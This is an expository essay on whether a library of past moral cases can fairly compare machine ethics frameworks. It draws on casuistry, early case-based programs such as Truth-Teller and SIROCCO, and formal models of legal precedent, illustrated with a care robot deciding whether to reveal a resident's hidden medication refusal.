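# Can a library of past cases adjudicate between competing machine ethics frameworks?

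## What is being compared, and what a fair comparison requires

Machine ethics researchers draw on computer science and moral philosophy to try to build machines that make morally acceptable choices. Such a machine must have some way of telling acceptable choices from unacceptable ones, and moral philosophers have not agreed on how to do that. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, found no consensus on which ethical theory suits any particular domain, or on which programming technique suits any particular theory. One proposal is to test every candidate framework on the same collection of described situations, compare its answers with recorded judgements, and prefer the framework whose answers match most closely.

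### A patient's secret

Suppose a care robot works in a residential home. A resident of sound mind tells it that for two weeks he has been hiding his heart tablets instead of swallowing them, and he asks it to tell nobody. The robot told him when it arrived, as it tells everyone, that conversations with it stay private. It can tell the nurse, keep quiet, or try to persuade him to tell her himself.

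The case is invented, but similar ones appear in the research literature. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), one resident pointed to a card marked "Trust" and told the interviewers that anything said to the robot would surely remain confidential. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a "Medication Dilemma", in which a robot detects that a resident has not taken a medicine and may report this immediately to an off-site care worker. A more serious version is among the classroom questions in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), which include whether a robot must inform the family if an elderly person asks for its help in preparing to end their own life.

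An act utilitarian holds that an act is right if and only if it yields a greater balance of good over bad, for everyone it affects, than any other act open to the agent. A machine on these lines would estimate the outcomes of each option and add them up. Leave persuasion aside and take some made-up numbers. A cardiac emergency counts as a loss of 100, its chance over the coming month is 10% if the robot keeps quiet and 2% if it tells, and the betrayal itself costs the resident 5. Silence then has an expected loss of 10 and telling a loss of 2 + 5 = 7, so the machine tells. But news travels in a care home. If twelve other residents each confide a little less afterwards, at a cost of 0.5 apiece, telling costs 13 and the verdict flips. The assurance of privacy enters the sum only through effects like these. For classic utilitarians, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*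 entry explains, a broken promise is wrong because of what it does to people afterwards, and the past act of promising has no weight of its own. (Strictly, they judged acts by their actual consequences. A machine that has to choose beforehand has only estimates.)

Immanuel Kant's central requirement is to act only on maxims, or personal policies, that one could also will as universal laws. A maxim has the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to achieve E". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* entry sets out the test in four steps: state the maxim, recast it as a law of nature that everyone follows, check whether such a world is conceivable, and ask whether one could rationally will to act on the maxim in it. Suppose the designers always meant the robot to report health risks, whatever it had promised. The robot's maxim is then roughly "I will promise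 privacy I do not intend to give, in order to get residents to talk". If everyone did this, nobody would believe such a promise, so it could not get anybody to talk. The maxim therefore fails at the third step, as Kant's example of the lying promise does, and the duty not to act on it has no exceptions.

But this makes the promise wrong, rather than the telling. If the robot had warned residents from the start that it would pass on dangers to life, its maxim would pass the third step. A Kantian would still have to apply Kant's other well-known formula, which forbids treating a person merely as a means, and ask whether the resident could consent to how the robot treats him. This does not fully settle what a robot that has already made the promise should do tonight.

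Virtue ethicists start from character. A virtue is a settled, excellent trait such as honesty or kindness, and practical wisdom is the understanding, gained mostly through experience, that lets someone act well in a particular situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) quotes the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's account, on which a wrong act is one that a practically wise person characteristically would not do. A virtue-based machine would therefore need some model of an experienced carer who is kind, honest and discreet. It would probably try to persuade him. It would ask whether he stopped because the tablets make him ill or because he is tired of other people managing him, and it would press him to speak to the nurse. If he refuses, kindness and discretion conflict, and a list of traits gives the machine little guidance.

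Contractualism, in the form T. M. Scanlon gave it, counts an act as wrong if it would breach any set of principles for general conduct that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. So a contractualist machine would compare principles for carers in general. Against "carers keep every secret", a resident who stopped his tablets in one bad week can object that the principle may cost him his life. Against "carers report every danger", a resident who has thought the matter through can object that it takes a decision about his own body out of his hands. The machine weighs such objections one person at a time. It may not pool them, a restriction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry treats as one of the main differences from utilitarianism. The mild distrust of twelve other residents, which tipped the utilitarian sum, amounts here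 to twelve small complaints that never become a large one. (Contractarianism, whose best-known modern defender is David Gauthier, is a different theory despite the name. It derives morality from the bargain that self-interested people would strike for mutual advantage.)

A case-based machine stores earlier cases with their verdicts, finds the ones most like the new situation and applies their verdicts to it, without using a general principle. If it has stored a case in which a nurse rightly broke a confidence to save a life, and another in which a doctor rightly accepted an adult's refusal of treatment, its verdict on the hidden tablets depends on which case the new situation resembles more. The approach is closest to particularism, the view that moral rules are rough guides at best and that a feature which matters in one situation may not matter in the next.

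Chen, Arkin and colleagues designed a machine of this kind in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*. Their robot helps older adults practise sorting pills and must choose between false encouragement and a frank assessment. It compares cases on only two features, whether the person is performing acceptably and whether they are calm or frustrated. The stored cases come from surveys of 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts. The designers filed the experts' answers by theory, so the robot can switch from "utilitarian" cases to "Kantian" ones. Case-based reasoning can thus be a rival to the other four approaches or just a technique for applying them.

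### Why engineers turned to shared dilemmas

Engineers building robots cannot wait for philosophers to choose among competing ethical theories. In *Cake, death, and trolleys*, Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018) treated this as a measurement problem, because the theories disagree about what is right and cannot be compared directly. Engineers routinely compare systems that work on different principles by running them on the same benchmark. Bjørgen and colleagues proposed using ethical dilemmas as the benchmark and built a prototype of an open repository to hold them. They also hoped that a system's answers would show which theory or values it follows, since manufacturers often keep the workings secret.

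Simulated dilemmas were already the most popular way of evaluating ethical machines when Nallur surveyed the field. He put "neutral" and "objective" in quotation marks when describing their appeal, and he knew of serious objections to them, but he expected engineers to keep using them until someone offered another objective test. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, found that the field still had no standard metric. Nearly half of the top-down systems they surveyed, which work from a stated theory to a decision, came with no evaluation.

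### Three things called a framework

A "machine ethics framework" may be a theory, a computer program or a set of instructions to a language model, and a result about one of these does not carry over to the others.

A theory is a set of principles about right and wrong. By itself it is usually too vague to give a verdict on a case about hidden heart tablets, because someone must first decide, for example, what counts as a harm or how to word a maxim. For a trial, a framework is a theory made definite enough that a machine, or a person acting for it, can get a verdict from a described case. The executor is the machine or person that applies the framework, and its fidelity is how accurately it does so, regardless of whether the framework is good.

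Software is one kind of executor, and it may carry out a theory badly. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, classified 48 ethical machines by theory and, separately, by how programmers had implemented it. Fifteen of the machines were purely deontological, working from rules or duties, and nine were purely consequentialist. None relied on virtue ethics alone. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that computer scientists who do not consult a philosopher may implement a faulty reading of a theory. Programming errors can do as much damage. Nallur describes a robot that follows Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics by attaching a penalty to each violation it predicts. He notes that a single typing mistake in the penalties could reverse the robot's priorities. A fair comparison would not count that mistake against the laws.

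A language model told to reason as a Kantian is another kind of executor. It typically receives the theory as a short description and fills in the rest from its training. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) sums up Kant's ethics in two sentences. Such summaries can change the theory. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes deontology as concerned only with actions and rules, regardless of outcome, and says a deontologist reasons coldly. But every Kantian maxim contains an end that the agent wants to bring about, so a model that followed this description literally would be applying a cruder theory than Kant's. The same paper examines whether a model keeps the same ethical stance when the wording changes but the moral tension does not. This concern hardly arises for a program that repeats a fixed calculation on fixed inputs.

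### The trial in five steps

The proposed comparison runs as follows.

1. Collect cases. Each describes a situation that calls for a choice and carries a verdict, such as permitted, forbidden or required. The result is a case library.
2. Encode the cases, which means translating each description into the inputs a framework needs: utilities for one, maxims for another.
3. Run every framework, through some executor, on every case.
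4. Score the output against the recorded verdicts.
5. Infer from the scores which framework is better.

Most of the cases may not affect the final comparison. Suppose two frameworks are tested on 100 cases, each with the verdict "permitted" or "forbidden", and score 95 and 91. If they gave the same answer on 90 cases, the whole difference comes from the other ten, of which the first framework got seven right and the second got three. Only the cases on which the frameworks disagree, called discriminating cases, can separate them.

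### What would make it fair

The collectors must not choose cases that favour one side. This is hard because philosophers devised many of the famous cases as objections to particular theories. In the trolley problem, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the surgeon case, a doctor can save five patients by killing a healthy person for the organs. Both trade one life for five, but act utilitarians can defend the first much more easily than the second. A library full of cases like the surgeon's would count heavily against act utilitarianism, and one full of cases in which keeping a rule leads to disaster would count heavily against strict Kantianism. Everyday cases seem more neutral, and Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that people, including experts, largely agree about them, but the frameworks will often agree about them too. The cases that best distinguish the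 frameworks are likely to be those whose verdicts are most open to dispute.

The encoding of a case must keep everything that each framework needs. If the resident's secret is recorded as "patient off medication, 10% risk, tell or stay silent", the utilitarian machine has most of what it needs. But the record omits the promise, which the Kantian machine needs, and the reason he stopped, which the virtue-based machine needs. A record format can therefore favour some frameworks before anyone enters a case. The prototype repository of Bjørgen and colleagues has a field for "duty values" but none labelled for utilities or character traits. They based the common format on duties because several existing systems already used them, which is sensible engineering but suits some theories better than others.

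Each framework must be executed equally competently. Otherwise the scores partly measure who had the better programmer, or which theory a language model applies best. *MoReBench* (2025) tested models on reasoning within a named theory and found average scores of 65.9% for Kantian ethics and 64.8% for act utilitarianism, but only 58.0% for virtue ethics and 56.7% for contractarianism. If these models executed the frameworks in a trial, a virtue-based framework that lost by a few points might have lost because the models apply virtue ethics poorly.

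Finally, the standard must not presuppose one of the competing theories. If the people who wrote the verdicts reached them by adding up welfare, the test already favors utilitarianism. A case-based machine has a similar advantage if its memory contains the test cases. Zhong and colleagues found that researchers across the field tend to test a machine against the standard used to design it, so those who build a machine on rules check it against those rules. One team proved that its robot would never choose an action it predicted would let a human fall into a hole unless every alternative led to the same fall. That is good evidence that the robot follows Asimov's first law, but it gives no reason to prefer that law to anything else. Tolmeijer and colleagues list three outside standards (the opinions of ordinary people, the opinions of ethicists, and the law) and find drawbacks in all of them.

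### What a win could support

If the comparison is fair and one framework comes out ahead, its supporters may want to conclude that its principles are what make acts right or wrong. That conclusion requires the library's verdicts to be correct, not merely popular. Philosophers dispute whether objective moral values exist at all, and Tolmeijer and colleagues note that much of the world once accepted slavery. Even correct verdicts may not be enough. A rule utilitarian follows whatever rules would maximise well-being in the long run, and those could turn out to be the same rules a Kantian follows. The two would then reach the same verdict on every case for incompatible reasons, so their scores would be identical.

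A more modest conclusion is that the framework matches the judgements of a particular community. Surveys can test this directly if the community is specified. For example, a machine might agree with the 100 people whom Chen and colleagues surveyed online in January 2020 about encouraging an older adult who is sorting pills. More surveys would be needed to find out how far that agreement extends to nurses, or to the residents of a care home in another country.

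The third possible conclusion is that the framework is safe enough for one kind of work. Tolmeijer and colleagues think evaluation is much easier when designers confine a machine to mundane decisions, and Nallur suggests ethics for single domains as an intermediate step. An overall score is a poor guide here, because a robot that gets 98 cases out of 100 right may still be unusable if somebody dies in the other two. A care home considering the robot would want to know how often it fails to tell a nurse something the nurse needs to know, and how often it reports something it should keep private. A cautious framework based on a doubtful theory might rarely make either error.

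## How casuistry reasons from settled cases

Casuistry answers a hard moral question by comparing it with paradigm cases, whose answers are already clear. Tremblay (1999), in *The New Casuistry*, recommends the method to practising lawyers and describes paradigm cases as examples on which most observers will readily agree. The lawyer reasons by analogy from those cases to the harder one. The casuists' experience is therefore a good guide to how much a case library can help.

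### From the confessional to the commission

The method was at its peak between about 1550 and 1650, when Jesuit priests used it to advise people in confession. Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician and religious writer, attacked them in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57) for being lenient about the sins of wealthy donors. By the mid-1700s "casuistry" had come to mean clever but bad moral argument, as it often still does. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to restore the method's reputation in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with a commission that the US Congress set up in the 1970s to recommend rules for research on human subjects. They reported that its members mostly agreed about what researchers should be allowed to do in a particular kind of study, but disagreed about why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people hold their judgements about cases more firmly than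 the principles they offer to explain them.

The commissioners' agreement is encouraging for anyone building a case library, because people can agree on a verdict without first agreeing on a theory. It helps less with the trial of competing frameworks, which needs cases that distinguish between them. The commissioners had also argued with one another for a long time, so they may have agreed more than strangers would.

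### Jonsen's three steps

In 1988 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published "It's over, Debbie", an anonymous account by a trainee doctor. One night a nurse called the doctor to see a young woman who was dying of ovarian cancer and whom the doctor had never met. The patient was in great distress and said only, "Let's get this over with." The doctor injected morphine, and she died within minutes. Jonsen used the case to demonstrate his method, whose steps he called morphology, taxonomy and kinetics.

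Morphology means working out the structure of the case. Jonsen holds that all cases of one sort share certain features, which he calls topics. In medicine, the topics are the patient's condition and treatment, the patient's wishes, the patient's quality of life, and circumstances such as family, law and hospital. Each topic has its own maxims, such as "relieve pain", "respect the patient's wishes" and "doctors must not kill". For a casuist, maxims are short moral sayings, not personal policies as they are for Kant. In Debbie's case, treatment had failed and she was suffering severely. Her request was a single ambiguous sentence, and the doctor was a stranger who consulted nobody who knew her.

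Taxonomy places the case in a series of similar ones. The doctor who kills a patient who wants to live is at one end, as a paradigm of wrongdoing. The doctor who gives a dying patient enough morphine to control the pain, knowing that it may shorten her life, is at the other, and most doctors accept that practice. The patient who asks to die, clearly and repeatedly, and whose own doctor eventually agrees, falls somewhere between them. Debbie's case looks closer to the wrongful end than the sympathetic account of it suggests, because the doctor had so little evidence that she was asking to die. She might have wanted the pain to stop, or the night to be over.

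Kinetics concerns how a change in circumstances moves the judgement. If Debbie had asked to die every day for a month, the case would move towards the disputed middle of the series. If the doctor had given just enough morphine to let her sleep, it would move to the permitted end. Jonsen adds that new circumstances can occasionally turn a marginal case into a paradigm.

A casuist has to judge how far each change moves the case, and the method has no unit for measuring this. Two careful casuists could set out the same series and place Debbie at different points in it. A machine would need an explicit measure of distance. The pill-sorting robot that Chen and colleagues designed has one, but it compares cases on only two features, and Debbie's case already has half a dozen that matter.

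### More than one paradigm

Carson Strong, another medical ethicist, proposed a version in which the casuist compares the new case with at least two paradigms. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, set out his procedure in five steps:

1. Identify the middle-level principles and the duties of particular roles that bear on the situation.
2. List the possible courses of action.
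3. List the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type differ from one another. These are the factors.
4. For each course of action, find a real or hypothetical paradigm case in which it would be justified, and the principle that would justify it.
5. Decide which paradigm the new case is closest to, factor by factor.

Suppose a twelve-year-old girl has bone cancer, and her parents refuse chemotherapy on religious grounds. (A Tennessee court dealt with a case much like this in 1983.) One possible paradigm is a newborn whose parents, as Jehovah's Witnesses, refuse a blood transfusion the baby needs. The doctors should override them. Another is a child whose cancer has returned after every treatment, and whose family declines one last, harsh drug. The doctors should respect that refusal. The figures below are made up.

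| Factor | Newborn, transfusion | Girl, chemotherapy | Child, last drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that treatment saves the child's life | 99% | 40% | 3% |
| Burden of treatment | Slight | Severe | Severe |
| Child's own view | None | Agrees with parents | Agrees with parents |
| Death without treatment | Within days | Within a year | Within a year |
| Verdict | Override | ? | Respect refusal |

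Two casuists can each reason carefully from a sound paradigm and still disagree about the girl's treatment. One who starts from the case of the newborn will notice that in both cases the parents are refusing, for religious reasons, a treatment that could save their child's life, and will override them. One who starts from the case of the last drug will notice the severe side effects and the girl's own agreement with the refusal, and will respect it.

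Strong's procedure is an improvement because it requires both comparisons, so neither casuist can overlook the other's paradigm. But it gives no rule for combining the results. On a simple count, the girl's case matches the last-drug case on three factors out of four. Many people would still treat her, because they think a 40% chance of living outweighs everything else in the table. Which case is closest depends on how much weight each factor gets, and that is one of the things utilitarians and Kantians disagree about.

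### When judgements about similar cases conflict

The philosopher Norbert Paulo has developed a procedure for people who notice that they have judged two similar cases differently. He builds on a model by Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, whose main example comes from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door. The mother very reluctantly decided that they must hand him over, since the Nazis would kill them all if they found him there. Her son Marius then asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. She found the idea of that family giving him up repulsive, saw no morally relevant difference between him and Jan, and changed her mind.

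Her two judgements were about different people, so they did not contradict each other logically. Campbell and Kumar call them practically inconsistent because they would have led to incompatible actions if the two cases had been the same case. In their model, a person first has a quick, intuitive response to each case. On reflection, the person sees that the cases are alike but the responses differ, and feels uncomfortable enough to want to do something about it. The person can then either give up the less secure judgement, as the mother did, or propose a relevant difference between the cases and test it on a new case. Peter Singer's argument about famine relief, which compares a starving child abroad with a child drowning in a nearby pond, shows how such a test works. Someone may object that the passer-by at the pond is the only person who can help. Singer tests this difference by adding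 some idle bystanders and asking whether the passer-by may now walk on.

Paulo thinks this is largely right but incomplete, because most moral problems do not come in pairs and some dilemmas involve no inconsistency. For example, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and both choices were good. So Paulo adds a stage in which the casuist draws a provisional rule from each resolved case. From Jan's case he gets, roughly, that a family may put itself at risk to help someone in unprovoked danger, provided there is a considerable chance of doing so without sacrificing the family. The casuist applies the rule directly to later cases that fit it. When a case fits badly, the casuist narrows the rule, using a method Paulo borrows from the common law. As the rules accumulate, fewer cases need analogy, and a large casuistic library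 comes to work rather like a rulebook with worked examples.

Curators of a case library could use the first part of this procedure as a check, by looking for pairs of similar cases with opposite verdicts. Such a pair suggests that one verdict is wrong or that the description leaves out a relevant difference, but it does not show which. Marius's mother could have replied that a family in Oslo should hand him over too, and her judgements would have been just as consistent. Paulo also points out that the outcome depended on her seeing Jan, a fellow Norwegian, as one of her own.

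### Objections and replies

Strong listed five objections to casuistry and argued that none of them succeeds against his own version and only one succeeds against Jonsen's. That one is presumably that casuists reach different conclusions when they choose different paradigms, since Jonsen compares the new case with only one. Strong replies by comparing the case with the rival paradigm as well. The case of the sick girl shows that this helps, but also that people must still agree on the weights.

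Some critics say that casuistry requires more shared views than modern societies have. A casuist can answer that it requires agreement only on the paradigm cases. People who disagree about euthanasia still agree that a doctor may not kill a patient who wants to live. Critics also complain that casuistry cannot produce consensus on controversial issues. That is true, but no other method can either, and an argument can be good without convincing everybody. Both replies are sound when casuistry is used in a hospital, but comparing machine ethics frameworks requires verdicts on the controversial cases.

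Casuists can answer another objection, that they cannot examine their intuitions critically, by testing an intuition about one case against intuitions about others, as Marius made his mother do. This works only if some other intuition conflicts with the mistaken one, so comparing the cases in a library will not reveal a prejudice present in all of them.

The remaining objection is that casuists cannot state the grounds of their conclusions. Strong's procedure partly answers this, because the casuist has to name the factors and the middle-level principle behind each paradigm. "Treat the girl, because treatment may well save her life" gives a reason that others can dispute. However, it does not explain why her chance of survival should outweigh her own wishes, as a utilitarian or a Kantian would expect it to.

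The bioethicist John Arras raised a different worry, that situations do not come labelled as cases of a particular kind. The care-home resident who hides his heart tablets could be filed under broken promises, medical confidentiality, an adult's right to refuse treatment, or danger to life, and each heading would lead to different paradigms. Whoever picks the heading has therefore made much of the moral judgement before comparing any cases. Paulo accepts that casuistry has no content of its own to settle this. A casuist has to start from a provisional framework supplied by a religion, a culture or a legal system, or from personal moral experience.

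### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

Bruce McLaren built two early programs that reasoned from cases. He later observed in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2006) that every ethical theory is hard to program without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation.

Truth-Teller, which he wrote with Kevin Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh, compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. It read each story as a network of people, relationships, possible actions and reasons for each action, rather than as ordinary English. The relationships came from a list of about 80 types. Every reason fell under one of four headings: fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm.

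In one pair, Victor is a young lawyer whose client needs a complex transaction of a kind he has never handled, and he must decide whether to admit this. Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers in mid-season that the star player is three months over the age limit. Truth-Teller worked through four phases:

- **Alignment.** The program matched similar reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. The program paired these because both fall under fairness. Terry's chance to set children an example of honesty had no counterpart in Victor's case.
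- **Qualification.** It compared the strength of the reasons. One reason was stronger than another if more critical consequences hung on it, or if it was ahead on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and behind on none. Victor's fairness reason was the stronger, because a client relies on a lawyer more than rival players rely on a coach.
- **Marshalling.** It selected the points to use in an argument.
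- **Interpretation.** It turned them into English.

The resulting text included an argument that Victor had the stronger duty of fairness, followed by an argument that Terry had the stronger case overall for telling the truth, since his motives were unselfish and his team had little to gain from silence. The program did not choose between these arguments or tell either man what to do. In another dilemma, a murderer asks Josh for the address of the murderer's last surviving ex-wife. When the program compared this dilemma with Victor's, it reported that the two were hard to compare because only Josh's put a life at stake.

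Five ethicists graded the program's texts from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. In one experiment, they read 20 comparisons of randomly selected pairs, mixed with two that people had written. In the other, they graded five comparisons, all involving Victor, as a set.

| Mean score | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
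| Human writers, 2 texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Truth-Teller, 5 Victor pairs | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker human text on all three measures, which is respectable for 1995. But there were only two human texts, and McLaren and Ashley acknowledged that the people and the program had not written about the same pairs of cases. Several graders also noted the lack of any "what if" analysis of the kind that Jonsen's kinetics requires. One of the five graders was Carson Strong, a leading advocate of comparing cases in this way.

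McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, dealt with engineering ethics, which already had a large library of cases. According to the US National Society of Professional Engineers, its Board of Ethical Review dates from 1954 and has issued more than 650 opinions on how the profession's code applies to particular situations. A principle such as "put public safety first" is too vague for a program to apply by deduction, but experts explaining a decision often link a principle to specific facts. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) treats these links as defining the principle through examples. SIROCCO used them to suggest which principles and past cases might be relevant to a new case. McLaren found that SIROCCO made better predictions with this information than without it, and that the information helped it beat a program that searched the full text.

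The approach is still in use. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (2026), a doctoral dissertation at Drexel University, describes ProEthica, which uses large language models to extract the structure of a case, including its roles, obligations and actions. This automates much of the encoding work. But Truth-Teller only compares cases and SIROCCO only finds relevant precedents, so both would have needed a further component to reach verdicts before they could be included in the trial.

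### Judge and competitor

Casuistry could be both a method for interpreting the library's cases and one of the frameworks that the library is supposed to test.

Tremblay treats casuistry both as a way of reading cases that is neutral between moral theories and as a competitor to them. On the first view, a lawyer need not know whether she is a Kantian or a utilitarian. She may reason from duty in one case and from consequences in another and be right both times. A judge who thinks like this will never conclude that either theory is better overall. But Tremblay, himself a casuist, also takes example cases from another scholar's article and compares a casuist's handling of them with the approaches based on theory and on virtue. He concludes that casuistry tends to be more coherent, more practicable and more reliable.

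The same thing can happen in a large library without anybody intending it. Suppose a library holds 60 paradigm cases and 40 harder ones, and its curators decided each harder case by finding the closest paradigm. A case-based machine with the same paradigms and weights will score 100 out of 100, because it repeats what the curators did. A utilitarian machine that agrees on all the paradigms but on only 30 of the harder cases will score 90, even if the curators were wrong about the other ten.

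When a theory conflicts with a paradigm case, a casuist counts the conflict against the theory, while a determined utilitarian may count it against the paradigm, as an unexamined prejudice. Reflective equilibrium, in which principles and verdicts correct each other, is a compromise between these positions. Scoring frameworks by their agreement with recorded verdicts assumes the casuist's position.

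Curators can reduce the problem by recording how they reached each verdict and by scoring the paradigms separately from the cases they decided by analogy. The frameworks give different verdicts on some paradigms, such as the surgeon case. But casuists choose paradigms because people of different views agree on them, so a library limited to paradigms would lose many of the cases on which the frameworks differ.

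## How precedent binds and how courts distinguish it

A casuist can choose which paradigm case to start from and how much weight to give each difference. Common-law judges have less freedom, because a higher court's earlier decision binds them even when they think it was wrong. Legal philosophers have worked out quite precisely what this obligation allows and forbids, and anyone with a case library can use their work to check a moral framework against past verdicts.

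A precedent's holding, or *ratio decidendi*, is the ruling on which its outcome rests. A later court can follow the precedent by applying the holding to the new case, or distinguish it by declining to apply the holding because the new case differs in a relevant way. Lawyers argue this way every day, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* entry reports no consensus on why such arguments have rational force, or whether they have any.

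### A rule about careless colleagues

In *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), an English court dismissed a claim by Charles Priestley, a butcher's assistant who had broken his thigh when his employer's overloaded van gave way. Later judges took the case to mean that a worker hurt by a colleague's carelessness could not sue their employer, a doctrine known as common employment. The court in *Hutchinson v York, Newcastle and Berwick Railway* (1850) followed it after two of the company's trains collided and killed one of its employees. In 1858 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied it to the death of a Scottish miner.

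By the 1930s judges were looking for ways around the doctrine. In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal v English* (1938), haulage machinery had crushed a miner on his way out of the pit. The House of Lords distinguished the older cases, holding that the employer had its own duty to provide a safe system of work and could not escape it by leaving the job to a manager.

In *Radcliffe v Ribble Motor Services* (1939), a coach driver died on a public road because a colleague drove another of the company's coaches carelessly. The House of Lords reinterpreted the earlier decisions as covering only workers engaged in the same activity. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, cites this narrowing of common employment as an example of what he calls restrictive reinterpretation. A court distinguishes a precedent by pointing to something in the new case that was missing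 from the old one, whereas in restrictive reinterpretation it points to something in the old case that is missing from the new one and treats it as essential, although the earlier judges did not rely on it. Parliament abolished the doctrine of common employment in 1948.

### What a precedent settles

It is not obvious how much a single decision should bind later courts. The philosopher John Horty (2025), in *The Logic of Precedent*, gives exact versions of two answers, called the result model and the reason model. (He now calls the result model the "a fortiori model".)

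Both models describe a case by its factors, each of which favours one side. A precedent has three parts: the facts X (the set of all factors present), the outcome s (the side that won), and the reason R (the set of factors the court relied on). Every factor in R must be in X and favour the winning side, but R need not include every factor that favours that side.

The result model uses only the facts and the outcome. A new situation Y is at least as strong for side s as the old situation X if two conditions hold:

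- Y contains every factor for s that X contains.
- Y contains no factor against s that X lacks.

If the facts of a new case favor one side at least as strongly as the facts of a precedent that side won, the court must decide the new case for that side. Otherwise, that precedent does not bind the court.

The reason model also uses the court's reason, R, and treats each decision as a ranking of reasons. If U is any set of factors that were present in the precedent and favoured the loser, and V is any set of factors favouring the winner that includes all of R, then the precedent establishes U < V, meaning that V outweighs U. A collection of cases, or case base, is inconsistent if it yields both U < V and V < U for some pair of reasons. A court may decide a new case for a side on a given reason only if adding that decision leaves the case base consistent. If no available reason for one side passes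 this check, the court must decide for the other.

### A worked example

Suppose a care robot's library holds one earlier case. A resident had secretly stopped injecting her insulin because the needle hurt, and a nurse could have solved the problem with a thinner needle. The robot had promised her privacy. The recorded verdict is that it should tell the nurse, and the recorded reason is the danger to her life. Four factors will be enough for this case and the ones that follow:

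- **d1**, for disclosure: silence puts a life in danger.
- **d2**, for disclosure: a nurse could easily put the problem right.
- **k1**, for secrecy: the robot promised privacy.
- **k2**, for secrecy: the resident has refused treatment after careful thought.

The precedent therefore has the facts {d1, d2, k1}, the reason {d1} and the outcome "disclose". It establishes {k1} < {d1}, and also {k1} < {d1, d2}, because adding a factor that favors disclosure cannot weaken the argument for disclosure.

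Suppose the life of the resident who hides his heart tablets is in danger (d1), the robot promised him privacy (k1), and there is no easy remedy (d2 is absent). Under the result model, the robot may decide either way, because without d2 the case for disclosure is weaker than in the precedent. Under the reason model, it must disclose, because keeping quiet on account of the promise would establish {d1} < {k1}, which contradicts the precedent. The lack of an easy remedy does not matter under the reason model, because the earlier verdict did not rest on one.

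Suppose instead that a nurse could easily help but the resident has thought the matter through and refuses treatment. The facts are {d1, d2, k1, k2}. Both models allow the robot to distinguish the precedent, since k2 is a factor for secrecy that the earlier case did not contain. The reason model also requires the robot's reason for secrecy to include k2. The robot cannot rely on the promise alone, because the promise ranks below the danger to life under the precedent.

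| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| d1, d2, k1 | Must disclose | Must disclose |
| d1, k1 | Open | Must disclose |
| d2, k1 | Open | Open |
| d1, d2, k1, k2 | Open | Open, but secrecy must rest on k2 |

Distinguishing a precedent leaves it in force and adds a new constraint on later decisions. If the robot keeps the secret because of k2, that decision establishes that k2 outweighs d1 and d2 together ({d1, d2} < {k2}). Under the reason model, the robot must also keep the secret in a later case where the only factors are d1 and k2.

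Restrictive reinterpretation has the opposite effect. Suppose somebody rewrites the reason for the insulin verdict as {d1, d2}, so that the case now supports disclosure when a life is in danger and the remedy is easy. The ranking {k1} < {d1} disappears, and the case with d1 and k1 can again be decided either way. Mullins proves that if later courts expand the reason for every precedent to include all the factors that favoured the winner, the reason model imposes the same constraints as the result model. Horty regards such rewriting as a form of overruling, in which a court rejects a precedent. Mullins calls it constrained overruling, because the facts and outcome of the old case still bind.

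The curators of a moral library face the same choice. If they record verdicts without reasons, only the result model can apply, and a precedent does not bind even a slightly weaker version of its case. Recording reasons lets each case bind more future cases, as long as nobody can later rewrite the reasons to suit a favoured framework.

Many features of moral cases also come in degrees, which makes even recorded reasons less binding. The chance of a heart emergency might be 1% or 40%, and a factor that is either present or absent cannot show the difference. When Horty extended the reason model to features with degrees, it collapsed into the result model again. He proposed a repair in *Modifying the reason model* (2020).

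### A consistency test for frameworks

These definitions suggest an alternative to counting how often a framework's verdicts match those in the library. The tester starts with a consistent library and applies the framework to a new case to get a verdict and a reason. The tester adds both to the library, as though a court had decided the case, then moves to the next case. The framework fails as soon as the library becomes inconsistent. Its verdict may differ from a precedent's outcome as long as some factor distinguishes the new case from the precedent.

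A simple utilitarian program could give each factor a fixed weight for the good or harm it usually involves, add up the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total. Suppose the weights are d1 = 8, d2 = 3, k1 = 5 and k2 = 4. A duty-based program could instead rank four duties and follow the highest one that applies: respect a considered refusal (k2), then protect life (d1), then keep promises (k1), then help where help is easy (d2).

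Both programs agree with the insulin precedent. Both also disclose when only d1 and k1 are present, the utilitarian program because 8 is more than 5 and the duty-based program because it ranks protecting life above keeping promises. But in the case with all four factors, the utilitarian program discloses, by 11 to 9, while the duty-based program keeps the secret. Both still pass, because each verdict on its own is consistent with the library.

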